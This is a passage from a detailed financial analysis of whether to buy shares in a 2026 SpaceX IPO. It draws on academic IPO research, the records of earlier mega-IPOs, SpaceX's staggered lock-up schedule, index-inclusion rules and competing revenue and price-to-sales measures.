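Public attention also seems to matter. *In Search of Attention* (2011), by Zhi Da, Joseph Engelberg and Pengjie Gao, used Google searches to measure interest in 185 companies that listed between 2004 and 2007. Companies that attracted a surge of searches before listing rose more on the first day. Those that had both a surge of searches and a large first-day gain tended to lose some of that gain within a year. SpaceX attracted a lot of attention, but its first-day gain was only average.

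These findings conflict less than they appear to, because shares with moderate first-day gains can do well for a year even if very expensive shares do badly over three or five years. But none of the studies includes a company close to SpaceX's size, and most of their data is more than 25 years old.

More recent averages from Ritter also give little reason to fear a moderate first-day gain. The 1,029 venture-backed companies with sales above $100 million rose an average of 22.7% on the first day and then beat the market over three years. The 2,984 companies of that size without venture backing rose 10.1% and then trailed the market by 8.0 percentage points. The groups differ in other ways, so this does not prove that a strong first day is good, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if popular debuts generally did worse.

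Some of the worst reversals come from low-priced IPOs, which have little in common with SpaceX's. From 2001 to 2023, 250 companies planned to sell their shares for less than $8 each. Their shares rose an average of 70.3% on the first day and then lost 60.2% over three years. The other 2,517 IPOs rose 17.7% and then gained another 16.6%.

### The IPOs of 1999 and 2000

The best-known evidence against buying popular new shares comes from the dot-com bubble. The 856 companies that listed in 1999 and 2000 rose an average of 64.6% on their first day, then lost an average of 53.1% over the next three years. These averages are weak evidence about any single company.

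The main problem is that all 856 companies went through the same crash. An average for the whole group does not show whether the companies that doubled on their first day did worse than those that barely moved. Companies that listed in 1999 rose 71.2% on the first day and gained another 22.1% over the next year, while those that listed in 2000 rose 56.4% and then lost 52.9% over the next year. The 1999 group, which had the larger first-day gain, also had the better first year because the crash was further away.

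Within the group, there is a hint that larger first-day gains were followed by larger losses. Venture-backed companies rose 80.9% on the first day and then lost 62.3%, while the rest rose 38.7% and then lost 38.6%. But many of these venture-backed companies were internet businesses, which would probably have fallen furthest regardless of their first-day gains.

Other years help show whether the bubble was an exception. The table groups the 44 listing years from 1980 to 2023 by average first-day return, using Ritter's annual figures and counting each year equally.

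| Average first-day return that year | Number of years | Average three-year market-adjusted return |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 13 | −10 points |
| 10% to 20% | 22 | −4 points |
| Above 20% | 9 | −40 points |

IPOs from years with moderate average first-day gains did slightly better than those from years with small ones. The poor results come from the nine years when the average gain was above 20%, and IPOs from eight of those years trailed the market. Seven of those nine years fall in two periods, 1998 to 2000 and 2019 to 2022, so this is closer to evidence from two booms than from nine separate years. It is still a reason for some caution about 2026. The average first-day return in 2025 was 29.3%, which is a more worrying sign for investors than SpaceX's 19%.

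### The record of ten very large IPOs

Few earlier IPOs were close to SpaceX's in size. The table covers ten of the best known, including the South Korean retailer Coupang, the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi, the electric car maker Rivian and the chip designer Arm. All but Visa and Airbnb were worth more than $50 billion at their offer prices. The later returns are approximate, exclude dividends and are measured from the first day's closing price. They are compared with the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, except for those of Saudi Aramco, whose shares trade in Riyadh.

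| Company and year | First-day return | One-year return | One-year return minus S&P 500 | Three-year return | Three-year return minus S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, 2008 | 28% | −5% | +35 points | 25% | +25 points |
| Facebook, 2012 | 1% | −30% | −60 points | 110% | +45 points |
| Alibaba, 2014 | 38% | −30% | −25 points | 90% | +65 points |
| Uber, 2019 | −8% | −20% | −25 points | −45% | −85 points |
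| Saudi Aramco, 2019 | 10% | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Airbnb, 2020 | 113% | 25% | −5 points | −5% | −30 points |
| Coupang, 2021 | 41% | −65% | −70 points | −60% | −90 points |
| Didi, 2021 | 1% | −80% | −70 points | −70% | −100 points |
| Rivian, 2021 | 29% | −65% | −50 points | −90% | −120 points |
| Arm, 2023 | 25% | 125% | +100 points | 300% by May 2026 | – |

Of the nine companies with an index comparison, seven trailed the index in their first year. The median one-year return for all ten companies was a loss of about 25%. This makes it easy to believe the claim, circulated in 2026, that the ten largest US IPOs fell by a median of 26% in their first year, although that list would differ from this one.

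The first year was a poor guide to the next two. Facebook's shares roughly tripled between their first and third anniversaries, and Alibaba's did almost as well, but Rivian's fell about another 70%. An investor who waited a year could buy Facebook at a much better price, but Rivian would also have looked like a bargain.

Ten companies are too few to establish much. A share has an even chance of doing worse than the true median for shares of its kind, so the chance that no more than one of ten independent shares does worse is 11 in 1,024. The chance that no more than one does better is the same. That leaves a 98% chance that the true median lies between the second-lowest and second-highest results. For the one-year returns in the table, that range runs from −65% to +25%, so these ten cases are compatible with a typical mega-IPO either losing most of its value in a year or making a healthy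 profit.

Even this range is probably too narrow. Airbnb, Coupang, Didi and Rivian all listed within 11 months of each other, near the end of a boom, so their returns were not independent.

The link with first-day demand is just as fragile, because it depends on one company, Arm. The five companies in the table with the largest first-day gains lost an average of 28% over the next year, compared with 1% for the other five. Without Arm, the average loss in the second group rises to about a third, so the companies with the largest first-day gains did better, not worse.

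A short list can also miss the rare winners. In Ritter's data, 8.9% of larger companies gained more than 200% in three years, so a random pick of ten larger companies has a 39% chance (0.911¹⁰) of including none of these winners.

Larger samples are more informative, but each has its own weaknesses. A Reuters analysis, published by Daily Sabah in May, covered the 50 most highly valued IPOs of the previous five years. An investor who bought all of them at the offer price would have gained an average of 27% by May 21, while the same money in the S&P 500 would have gained 53%. The index did better about three-quarters of the time, and people who bought during the first day of trading did even worse than those who paid the offer price. The holding periods range from a week to five years, so the 26-point gap is not an annual figure. The sample also starts in 2021, a very bad year to buy newly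 listed shares.

For Truist's 30 technology IPOs, the largest fall in the first year averaged 55%. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX, Anthropic, OpenAI Can Rewrite History for Megacap IPOs* (2026), which Advisor Perspectives republished in full, used this as evidence that such shares usually slump. But many of the shares recovered, so the sample still gained on average over the full year. The figure is good evidence that patient buyers often get a chance to pay less, but they would have needed to recognize the low point when it came.

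For two companies in these analyses, first-day trading was a poor guide to later returns. Shares of the design software company Figma nearly quadrupled in their first session in July 2025, but by May 2026 they were 35% below the offer price. An investor who bought near the first-day high had lost more than 80%. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had to shrink its offering in March 2025 and closed its first day exactly at the offer price. Its shares then rose more than 400% in three months, and in June 2026 they were still up over 150%, despite having fallen 44% from their peak.

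### Are these companies too large for the old pattern?

Some investors thought the record of earlier listings would not apply to SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. Max Gokhman of the asset manager Franklin Templeton argued that such huge companies would quickly take up a large share of both stock indexes and ordinary investors' attention. Index funds have to buy a company once it joins their index, whatever the price, and many other fund managers are reluctant to leave out a company that makes up a noticeable part of the market. That could give the shares support that earlier IPOs lacked. The three companies are also leaders in AI, the business investors were most eager to own.

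Some evidence supports this argument. Ritter (2011) concluded that for companies with at least $50 million in annual sales before listing, knowing that they had recently gone public did not help predict their returns. SpaceX's sales were more than 370 times that threshold.

But index funds' purchases are predictable, and other investors can buy ahead of them. Some analysts warned on the first day that SpaceX's price might already include the benefit of those purchases. Gokhman did not think size would make the shares safe either. He thought they might rise rapidly at first, then face heavy selling when employees and early investors became free to sell.

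Size also limits how much a share can gain. Facebook was worth about $104 billion at its offer price in 2012, and by June 2026 its shares had risen more than 1,400%. The same gain would take SpaceX from $1.77 trillion to more than $26 trillion. The big winners that lift the average return on IPOs mostly started out much smaller, so an investor who pays a high price for a trillion-dollar company cannot count on a similar gain to make up for it.

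Ritter was concerned about the price rather than the size. He told Reuters that every company with a very high price-to-sales ratio has "a compelling story" about its future, but things can go wrong. SpaceX's ratio was about four times Nvidia's. Saudi Aramco, the only earlier company to list at more than $1 trillion, was highly profitable and far cheaper relative to its sales, yet its shares were roughly flat over their first three years.

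## How do a small float, lock-ups and index rules move the price in the first months?

A small float can push the price of a new share too high, because the few shares on sale go to the buyers who think most highly of the company. The price may then fall as lock-ups end and more shares become tradable, though that fall has averaged only about 1.5%. SpaceX fits this account only in part, because its shares fell by half from their peak before any insider could sell, then rose for almost two months while the number of tradable shares quadrupled.

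### Why a small float favors optimists

The economist Edward Miller set out the basic argument in 1977. Suppose ten investors value a share at $10, $20 and so on up to $100, and each has the money to buy one. Their average estimate is $55. If the company sells only two shares, the two investors with the highest estimates get them, and the price can be as high as $90. If it sells five, the price can be no higher than $60, because the three extra buyers value the share less, even though nobody's estimate has changed.

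Pessimists can bring the price down by selling short. In the two-share case, if everyone who thinks the share is too expensive borrows one and sells it, the borrowed shares need buyers too. The price then settles at about $50, where six investors hold two shares sold by the company and four sold by short sellers. So a small float inflates the price only if investors disagree a lot and short selling is difficult.

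Analysts disagreed widely about SpaceX's value, and short sellers had few shares to borrow. Morningstar valued the shares at $63, while Raymond James, one of the banks that sold them, later published a target of $800. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the lock-up barred early investors from selling, lending or hedging their shares, with some exceptions. That left the shares from the IPO, less than 5% of the total. In Stocktwits' *SPCX Stock Suffers First Post-IPO Drop*, an analyst named Black said that while the stock was soaring "there were few outlets for selling."

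Palm, a maker of handheld computers, is an extreme example of how a small float can raise a share price. In March 2000 its parent company, 3Com, sold about 5% of Palm and planned to give the rest to 3Com's own shareholders, at roughly 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at about $95, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $140, but it closed at about $82. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler, who studied the case in 2003, concluded that investors could not borrow enough Palm shares to profit from the gap and close it. SpaceX floated a similar fraction of its shares, but there is no second share price, like 3Com's, from which to work out how much of its value in June came from scarcity.

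One objection to Miller's argument is that lock-up dates are public, so an investor who expects the price to drop to $60 when more shares arrive should not pay $90 beforehand. Harrison Hong, José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong suggested in 2006 that a buyer may still knowingly pay more than a share seems worth, in the hope of selling it to someone even more optimistic. In their model, a smaller float makes this kind of bubble larger, and the bubble shrinks when lock-ups end.

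### What usually happens when a lock-up ends

Laura Field and Gordon Hanka published the best-known study of lock-up expiries in 2001, using 1,948 lock-ups from IPOs between 1988 and 1997. Shares had an average abnormal return of -1.5% over the three days around the expiry, and trading volume rose by about 40% and stayed higher. The fall was larger at companies with venture capital backing. Patrick Corrigan, a law professor at the University of Notre Dame, gave the same average in Mac's article on the coming releases, *SpaceX’s bumpy ride on the stock market may get bumpier*.

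Even 1.5% is odd for an event that everyone can see coming, but it is too small to be worth much to an investor. Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson found that trading costs would use up the profit from betting on it. It would also be hard to notice in SpaceX's shares, which moved up or down by an average of 5.7% a day over the 13 trading days after the debut, according to daily prices in Investing.com's *SpaceX (SPCX) Historical Data* (2026).

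Ofek and Richardson later made the bolder claim that the expiry of many lock-ups helped to end the dot-com bubble in 2000. Axios' *SpaceX is testing market gravity* (2026) mentioned that research just before SpaceX's first lock-up release. But Paul Schultz found in 2008 that internet shares fell whether or not their own lock-ups were ending. This suggests that a general change of opinion about internet companies mattered more than the extra shares coming onto the market.

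SpaceX could still be an exception, since it had so many more shares locked up. Morningstar's *Why SpaceX’s earnings will likely be followed by a wave of stock* quotes Matthew Kennedy of Renaissance Capital as saying that the average company sells about 20% of its shares in its IPO. If all locked-up shares became available to trade, the average company's float would grow to five times its original size and SpaceX's to about twenty times. Jay Ritter also told Mac that a small float could magnify price swings in both directions.

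### SpaceX's lock-up schedule

SpaceX replaced the usual single release after 180 days with a longer and much more complicated schedule. Musk may not sell any of his roughly 6.4 billion shares for 366 days. Some other large holders agreed to keep about 1.8 billion shares locked beyond 180 days, with releases from early 2027 until after that year's second-quarter results. Everyone else, with about 4.7 billion shares, could sell in stages from August 6 to December 8, 2026.

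Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk can’t sell a single SpaceX share for a year*, counted 15 release dates for SpaceX's locked-up shares. Avery Marquez told her that if everyone wanted to sell at once, it "could be catastrophic to the share price." Ali Perry, a lawyer at Mayer Brown, similarly told BNN Bloomberg (2026) that the market would probably be better off without "one big lock-up cliff." Airbnb, Reddit and other technology companies had already shortened or staggered their lock-ups. But Lise Buyer, who advises companies on IPOs, had never seen such a large percentage released before day 180. According to SpaceX's figures, it was 83% of the shares in the 180-day group.

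The table adds up the releases in the prospectus. The figures are upper limits, because many owners keep their shares once they can sell them. The percentages are based on a total of 13.57 billion shares.

| Date in 2026 | Shares newly free to trade | Total free to trade | Percentage of all shares | Price move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 (IPO) | 639 million | 0.64 billion | 5% | +19% |
| August 6 | 912 million | 1.55 billion | 11% | +6% |
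| August 20 | 319 million | 1.87 billion | 14% | – |
| September 9 and 10 | 378 million | 2.25 billion | 17% | −4% during September 9 |
| September 24 | 328 million | 2.58 billion | 19% | 0% |
| October 9 | 328 million | 2.90 billion | 21% | – |
| Late October (two releases) | 1.63 billion | 4.53 billion | 33% | −9% on the day of the larger one |
| December 8 (due) | 798 million | 5.33 billion | 39% | – |

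The December release is so large because an optional release in August never happened. Early investors could have sold another 456 million shares in August if the price had closed at $175.50 or more, 30% above the offer price, on at least five of the ten trading days up to the first earnings report. The price was far below that, so the release of those shares moved to December.

About 60% of SpaceX's shares will still be under lock-up after December 8. Most of these are Musk's, and they unlock in June 2027. Morningstar reports that he has said he does not plan to sell, and Ritter told Gerut it would not be surprising if Musk sold none.

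### Index rules and "manufactured scarcity"

The sooner a new company joins an index, the sooner index funds have to buy it. Nasdaq used to wait at least three months before adding a newly listed company to the Nasdaq-100, its index of large companies. SpaceX asked for early entry as a condition of listing on Nasdaq, and on March 30 the exchange shortened the wait for very large companies to 15 trading days. SpaceX joined the index on July 7. Three other index providers, CRSP, FTSE Russell and MSCI, also added it within 25 days of the listing, according to *A billion SpaceX shares unlock Thursday. Wall Street isn’t worried* (Roytburg, 2026).

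S&P, which runs the S&P 500, asked investors about a similar change and then decided against it. To join the index, a company still needs 12 months of trading and a profit both in its latest quarter and over its last four quarters combined. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and cannot join before June 2027.

Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, accused SpaceX of "the greatest degree of manufactured scarcity we've ever seen in an IPO." He expected index funds to need $30 billion to $50 billion of the $75 billion of shares on offer, which he thought would drive the price up sharply and leave ordinary savers paying too much.

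Galloway was right that the float was small and that SpaceX had sought faster index entry. But the small float also has a more innocent explanation, which is that SpaceX would have had to raise about $354 billion, almost 14 times the previous record, to sell the usual 20% at the offer price. Kennedy thought a float of about 5% made sense for a company this size, though he still saw the locked shares as a large burden on the price.

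The main counterargument is that most indexes weight a company by its float. A company worth $1.5 trillion with 5% of its shares trading counts as a $75 billion company. If index funds own a fifth of other companies' tradable shares, they need a fifth of SpaceX's too, whether its float is 5% or 50%. A small float therefore reduces the number of shares they have to buy and doesn't by itself make the shortage worse. But Nasdaq counted SpaceX at three times its float, so funds that follow the Nasdaq-100 had to buy three times as many shares as they would have if it had used the actual float.

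Index funds still bought much less than Galloway had feared. He estimated that SpaceX could make up 4% to 6% of the Nasdaq-100, but on July 22 it was 0.98% of the Invesco QQQ Trust, a large fund that tracks the index. According to Morningstar, QQQ held 39.7 million SpaceX shares worth $4.57 billion, or about 6% of the float. JPMorgan had estimated that entry into the Nasdaq-100 moved only $4 billion of shares into index funds, which looks too low if QQQ alone held more than that. But even purchases of $6 billion or $7 billion would have been less than investors traded on an ordinary day at the start of July. An investor with $50,000 in one broad market fund, which includes thousands of companies, held about $57 of SpaceX at first.

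The price fell rather than jumped when the index funds bought. It dropped 4.5% on July 10 and another 4.2% on July 13, reaching a new low less than a week after SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100, according to Thairath Online's *SpaceX Shares Hit Record Low, Down 7% Since IPO Launch* (2026). Traders knew the date in advance and could buy early. Roytburg reported that two teams at the hedge fund Millennium made about $3.6 billion in June from trades of this kind. The index rules may therefore have helped lift the price in June, as traders bought ahead of the funds, and that support may have ended once the funds had bought.

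Index funds also buy more shares as lock-ups end. If the float triples and the price stays the same, SpaceX's weight in a float-weighted index triples too, although index providers usually update float figures only once a quarter. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that early index entry was "a little bit of a bailout" because it created steady buyers just as insiders became free to sell. Morningstar's Nicolas Owens expected the extra shares to outweigh this demand.

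### The share price from June to December

SpaceX's shares fell below their first close of $160.95 before any locked-up shares were released. The stock rose almost 20% on June 15, its second day of trading, and reached $225.64 on June 16 before closing at $201.80. On June 22, as the company launched a $20 billion bond sale, it fell 16% to $154.60.

July was worse: the shares lost 37%, and on July 16 they closed below the offer price for the first time, at $131.11, according to Redmond, in *SpaceX postponed a crucial launch*. Gerut's article with the three rules, published on July 22, gave a price of about $160, which was above the offer price. That was roughly correct about three weeks earlier, at the beginning of July, but QQQ's holdings imply a price of about $115 on July 22, below the offer price.

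Short sellers had become much more active by then. Mac cites an estimate from the data company S3 Partners that they held positions worth nearly $25 billion, or 34% of the float. Their selling probably explains some of the fall, because it adds to the number of shares on offer just as a lock-up release does. The pessimists missing from the market in June had therefore arrived before any insider could sell.

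SpaceX's lowest close, $108.27, came on August 5, the day after its first earnings report as a public company and the day before the first lock-up release. The shares had also traded as low as $104.83. Then, on the day the number of tradable shares more than doubled, the price rose 6.1% to $114.92, according to KIRO 7's *SpaceX shares rise even as company insiders get a chance to sell* (2026).

The share price kept rising through most of the next two months. Digrin's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SPCX)* (2026) lists monthly prices of $143.69 for the end of August and $150.86 for the end of September. By then up to 2.6 billion shares could trade, four times as many as on August 5, and the price was 39% higher. The September 9 release coincided with a fall of more than 4%, but the one on September 24 had almost no effect.

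October's main release looks more like what Miller's argument predicts. *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (Carter, 2026) reports that about 1.3 billion shares were released from lock-up two trading days after the third-quarter results, and that the price fell about 9% that day. Investors traded 197 million shares, so the newly freed holders sold at most 15% of their released shares. By November 5 the price had dropped to $123.62. It recovered to $138.74 on December 3 and closed at $132.01 on December 4, the most recent figure in Investing.com's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX)* (2026).

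The table shows what a SpaceX share bought at different prices had gained or lost by that close.

| Purchase | Price | Result by December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, June 11 | $135.00 | −2% |
| Opening trade, June 12 | $150.00 | −12% |
| First close, June 12 | $160.95 | −18% |
| Highest price, June 16 | $225.64 | −41% |
| Lowest close, August 5 | $108.27 | +22% |
| Close after the first release, August 6 | $114.92 | +15% |
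| End of September | $150.86 | −12% |

An investor who bought at the $135 offer price had a small profit on December 3 and a small loss a day later, so it is too early to say whether that was a good price. Buying at the first close has clearly worked out badly so far. Waiting did not always help, since an investor who bought at the end of September paid slightly more than the opening price on June 12.

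### Why did the price rise as shares came free?

The simplest explanation for the rise on August 6 is that investors had sold before the first lock-up release. Owens thought the coming releases might account for a good deal of the summer slump, and if so, the price had little further to fall when the first one arrived. This is plausible, but it is an easy explanation to give after any rise, and a fall that day could have been blamed on the same releases.

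Ritter gave Axios another possible reason. Short sellers eventually have to buy back the shares they borrowed, and some might do so just as insiders began to sell. Short sellers did reduce their positions, but by far too little to absorb the new supply. S3's figure of 34% of the float is about 217 million shares sold short. Equibles' *Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026) puts the number at 167 million in early November, a drop of about 50 million. By then, the releases had made as many as 3.9 billion shares available to sell. Short covering may have helped on particular days in August, but it cannot account for two months of gains.

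The releases' effect on the price is also hard to separate from the effect of business news, because SpaceX tied the two largest releases to its quarterly results, with each coming two trading days later. In August the price fell nearly 14% on the day after the results and rose 6% on the day of the release, a combined loss of about 9%. Nobody can tell how much of either move came from the earnings and how much from the shares about to trade.

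The shortage of shares fits the price moves of the first few days best. Demand was enormous, the float was tiny and short selling was hard, and the price rose 40% above the first close before falling back. By November, pessimists could bet against SpaceX much more easily than in June, but relatively few did, and short positions were below 4% of the shares that could trade. The price of about $130 probably reflected a wider range of opinion than $225 had, though that doesn't make it correct.

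### How long should an investor wait?

Waiting a few days avoids the first-day rush but may mean buying at a worse price. Anyone who waited until June 16 bought SpaceX near its peak. Krigman, Shaw and Womack also found that shares with moderate first-day gains tended to keep doing well for a year, so little research supports waiting a few days.

The end of the lock-up is a more natural date to wait for, but the usual fall of 1.5% is a small gain for waiting six months. SpaceX's lock-up also ends in stages. The stock's lowest close came a day before the first release, and an investor waiting for December 8 would have seen the price rise by more than a fifth from there. The better reason to wait is that after six months investors have at least one quarterly report to read, usually two, and short sellers have had time to act on their doubts.

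The three volatile years Marquez describes matter to an investor who may need the money soon, but three years is too long to wait for someone seeking a better return. In Ritter's data, companies with sales of at least $1 billion showed little underperformance over that period. An investor who waited three years to buy Facebook would have paid more than twice its first closing price.

Six months to a year is the easiest interpretation to defend. Since 2000, the average IPO has lagged most in its first year, and Dimensional found that most of the largest IPOs trailed the market over that period. That evidence comes from much smaller companies or a short list of famous ones, so it supports only a rough range. For SpaceX, that means December 2026 to June 2027, when the lock-up on Musk's shares ends and the company will have traded long enough to meet the S&P 500's requirement.

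## What does revenue show, and what can it hide?

Revenue shows that people are paying for what a company sells, and companies with very little revenue have usually been poor investments. But SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI all have billions of dollars in revenue, so avoiding low-revenue companies does little to help an investor choose between them or decide what any of them is worth. Revenue figures for the same business can also differ widely, depending on who calculates them and how.

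### Paying customers instead of "eyeballs"

Witheiler is responding to people who compare the AI boom to the dot-com bubble, when investors often judged internet companies on what Gerut calls an "eyeball basis", or audience size, even though an audience may never pay for anything. Witheiler says the AI developers' customers "are opening their wallets and spending gigantic amounts of money". Spending is better evidence of a useful product than audience size, since few businesses keep paying for a tool that does nothing for them.

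In Ritter's data, the median technology company that listed during the dot-com boom, in 1999 or 2000, had annual sales of about $12 million. OpenAI's annualized revenue of $25 billion in early 2026 was roughly 2,000 times that.

Sales have also predicted later returns better than profits have. Among companies with sales above $100 million, those losing money when they listed trailed the market by 2.3 percentage points over three years, while the profitable ones trailed it by 3.0. Among smaller companies, even the profitable ones trailed by 25.3 points.

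But the benefit of higher sales seems to stop at around $100 million. Companies with sales above $1 billion did about as well as those with sales of $100 million to $500 million, so it is not clear that $18.7 billion is a better sign than $200 million. Most newly listed companies now pass the $100 million mark anyway, as 61% of those in Ritter's count did in 2025.

A strict revenue rule would also have kept investors out of Yahoo, which had little revenue when it listed in April 1996. Its shares rose 153.8% on the first day and almost 3,600% over the next three years, the highest return from the offer price in Ritter's data. Yahoo later had real paying customers, but many were internet companies that depended on the same boom and bought ads with their investors' money. When they failed, Yahoo's revenue fell from about $1.1 billion in 2000 to about $700 million in 2001.

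### Trailing revenue, run rate and forecasts

Trailing revenue is a company's sales over the past year. A run rate scales up sales from a recent month or quarter to a full year, and a forecast is an estimate of future sales. For a fast-growing company, the three can differ widely.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has sales of $1 billion in January and adds $100 million every month, reaching $2.1 billion in December. At the end of the year, all of these figures are correct:

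| Measure | Revenue | Price-to-sales ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing revenue (January to December) | $18.6 billion | 54 |
| Run rate (December times 12) | $25.2 billion | 40 |
| Forecast for next year, if growth continues | $33.0 billion | 30 |

The run rate gives the best idea of how big the business is now, but it assumes that every customer stays for a year and that the month chosen was a normal one. No accounting standard defines it, so companies can largely choose what to include. Trailing revenue understates the current size of the business, but it is the only one of the three measures that counts only revenue already earned.

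OpenAI had sales of $13 billion in 2025 and expected to more than double them in 2026, according to the summary site Index.vn. The site puts the company at 65 times sales, which implies a value of about $845 billion. Dividing that value by the $25 billion run rate instead gives a ratio of 34, so OpenAI looks about half as expensive at the same price.

Revenue forecasts leave the most room for disagreement. Goldman Sachs privately projected that SpaceX would have revenue of $474 billion in 2030, and Morgan Stanley projected $330 billion. SpaceX's revenue was $18.7 billion in 2025, so it would have to grow by 91% a year to reach the first figure and by 78% a year to reach the second. The difference between the two projections is almost eight times SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Both banks were lead underwriters of the IPO and stood to earn fees from selling the shares.

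### Gross and net revenue

AI developers sell some of their services through cloud companies and can count those sales in two ways. Suppose a business pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model, and the cloud company keeps $30 and passes on $70. The developer reports $100 of revenue and a $30 expense under gross accounting, or $70 of revenue under net accounting. It ends up with $70 either way, but its revenue is 43% higher under gross accounting.

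Under US accounting rules, the choice between the two methods depends mainly on whether the developer controls the service before the customer receives it or only supplies it to a partner who makes the sale. Two companies with different contracts can therefore correctly use different methods.

Comparing gross and net revenue figures can mislead investors. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a run rate of $50 billion under the gross method and $40 billion under the net method. Its price is 20 times the first figure and 25 times the second. Growth is just as easy to misjudge. If the developer's net run rate was $25 billion a year earlier, it has grown by 60%, but comparing that earlier figure with the new gross one would show growth of 100%. Gerut's article sets Anthropic's $47 billion beside OpenAI's $25 billion, but those figures are some months apart and may count partner sales differently.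 A prospectus is more useful than a headline for such comparisons because it has to explain the accounting method.

### SpaceX's two large computing customers

Revenue is also worth more if it is likely to last. On May 6, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business $1.25 billion a month for all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 220,000 Nvidia chips. On June 5, a week before the listing, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month to use about 110,000 chips. Google's contract runs until 2029, with a lower rate through September 2026.

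At full price the two contracts bring in $2.17 billion a month, or about $26 billion a year. SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 averaged $1.56 billion a month. Judged by revenue, this was a large improvement in a few weeks.

However, both contracts could reportedly be ended on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore count on only about three months of payments at any time, or $6.5 billion at full rates, even though the Google contract nominally lasts for years. The customers might well stay much longer, because AI developers were short of computing power in 2026 and moving work between data centers takes effort. But Google builds its own data centers and designs its own chips, so it may need SpaceX's computing power only until it has enough of its own.

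SpaceX would also depend heavily on these two customers, which would account for 58% of revenue if the rest of its business stayed at its 2025 level. Its satellite internet service, Starlink, had about 10 million subscribers at the start of 2026. They can cancel too, but they are unlikely to all do so in the same quarter.

The Anthropic contract also shows how one AI company's revenue can be another's cost. At $15 billion a year, it equals about 32% of Anthropic's May run rate. For every $100 that Anthropic's customers spent, roughly $32 would go to SpaceX and count as revenue again, so the two companies would report $132 between them.

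Both companies can properly count this money as revenue, just as a flour mill and a bakery both count the same flour in their sales. But growth in SpaceX's AI revenue and growth in Anthropic's revenue are not independent signs of demand. If Anthropic's customers cut back, Anthropic could give notice, and SpaceX would lose the income three months later. Part of the money may also come from investors rather than customers, since an AI developer that spends more than it earns has to use investors' money to pay its suppliers. Buying shares in both companies therefore spreads risk less than it seems to.

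### Is SpaceX priced at 95, 67 or 40 times sales?

At the offer price, SpaceX was valued at $1.77 trillion, about 95 times its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion. Most published ratios are close to this, with small differences due to rounding and to valuations that ranged from $1.7 trillion to $1.8 trillion. Before the listing, Reuters reporter Randewich wrote that the ratio would be nearly 100, compared with 24 for Nvidia. At the first closing price of $160.95, the ratio was about 113.

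Some reports gave a ratio of 67 times trailing sales, which implies a value of about $1.25 trillion based on 2025 revenue. This is far below the value at the offer price but close to the combined valuation of SpaceX and xAI when they merged in February, so the ratio is probably out of date. Index.vn also seems to have used an old valuation, because it describes SpaceX as cheaper than the software company Palantir, at 75 times sales. At 95 times sales, SpaceX was more expensive than Palantir, which had the highest ratio in the S&P 500.

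24/7 Wall St.'s *Top IPO Expert* (2026) gets the ratio of 40 by dividing a value of $1.75 trillion by forecast sales for 2026, which must therefore be about $44 billion. That forecast was demanding. Even if Anthropic and Google had paid the full rates from the day they signed, their contracts would have brought in only about $16 billion by the end of the year. The rest of SpaceX would have needed to bring in about $28 billion, almost 50% more than in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, Starlink's revenue was only 14% above its 2025 average, and the AI business's revenue had barely grown.

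Ritter's warning about IPOs above 40 times sales is based on trailing sales, so this multiple of 40 isn't comparable. SpaceX is at 95 times trailing sales, more than twice Ritter's threshold.

SpaceX's price-to-sales ratio is also well above those of the dot-com companies. The median technology company listed at 26.5 times sales in 1999 and 31.7 times in 2000, at the offer price. In most other years since 1980, the median was between 2 and 9. Witheiler is right that companies like SpaceX have far more revenue than the dot-com companies did, but buyers of SpaceX paid about three times as much for each dollar of revenue.

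### What happened to the most expensive IPOs

Press accounts of how such expensive IPOs performed seem to contradict each other, although they all rely on Ritter. In June, *The Summer of Mega-IPOs*, from the American wealth manager Carson Group, reported that companies valued above 40 times sales lost an average of 44.8% over three years and trailed the market by 58.5 points. The hedge fund manager Kass (2026), in *Even More SpaceX*, shared a post with almost the same figure and a shortfall of 76% against similar companies. But in July, The Motley Fool's *Should You Buy SpaceX Stock Below $135 Per Share?* gave an average gain of 3.1%, only 15.4 points behind the market. *Mind your market multiples* (2026), from the South African business site Currency, also gives the 15.4 figure.

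Ritter most likely sorted the companies twice, once using the offer price for both the ratio and the return, and once using the first closing price for both. The table shows the results for companies with sales of at least $100 million.

| | Measured at the offer price | Measured at the first close |
|---|---|---|
| Companies above 40 times sales | 14 | Not reported |
| Average first-day return | 35.4% | 93.6% |
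| Average three-year return | 3.1% | −44.8% |
| Average market-adjusted return | −15.4 points | −58.5 points |
| Reported by | The Motley Fool, Currency | Carson Group |

The first-day returns support this explanation. A company that lists at 25 times sales and doubles on its first day is above 40 times sales at the first close but not at the offer price. The second group would therefore include many companies whose shares rose sharply on the first day, and its average first-day return is indeed much higher. Such rises were common during the bubble. Among technology companies that listed in 1999, the median went from 26.5 times sales at the offer price to 43 times at the first close.

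A chart note from Charles Schwab gives a different starting point for the 15.4-point shortfall, the first close. That can't be right, because the same chart shows that the cheaper IPOs beat the market. Measured from the first close, companies with sales above $100 million trailed the market by about 3 points on average. The 14 most expensive IPOs are too few to explain that, since a 15.4-point shortfall for 14 of 4,110 companies would lower the average by only 0.05 points. Measured from the offer price, companies of this size beat the market by 13.6 points on average, which fits the chart.

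So the better figure is a shortfall of 15.4 points for someone who got SpaceX shares at $135, and a shortfall of 58.5 points for someone who bought at the first close. The average gain of 3.1% from the offer price is also far below the 53.3% average for all companies with sales above $100 million.

The sample is small, but 12 of the 14 companies trailed the market, according to Currency. Ritter's distribution of returns suggests that roughly 60% of larger IPOs trail the market even when bought at the offer price. If the 14 were ordinary IPOs with independent results, the chance that at least 12 would trail is about 4%. The true chance is probably higher, because very high ratios are concentrated in a few boom years and the results therefore probably weren't independent.

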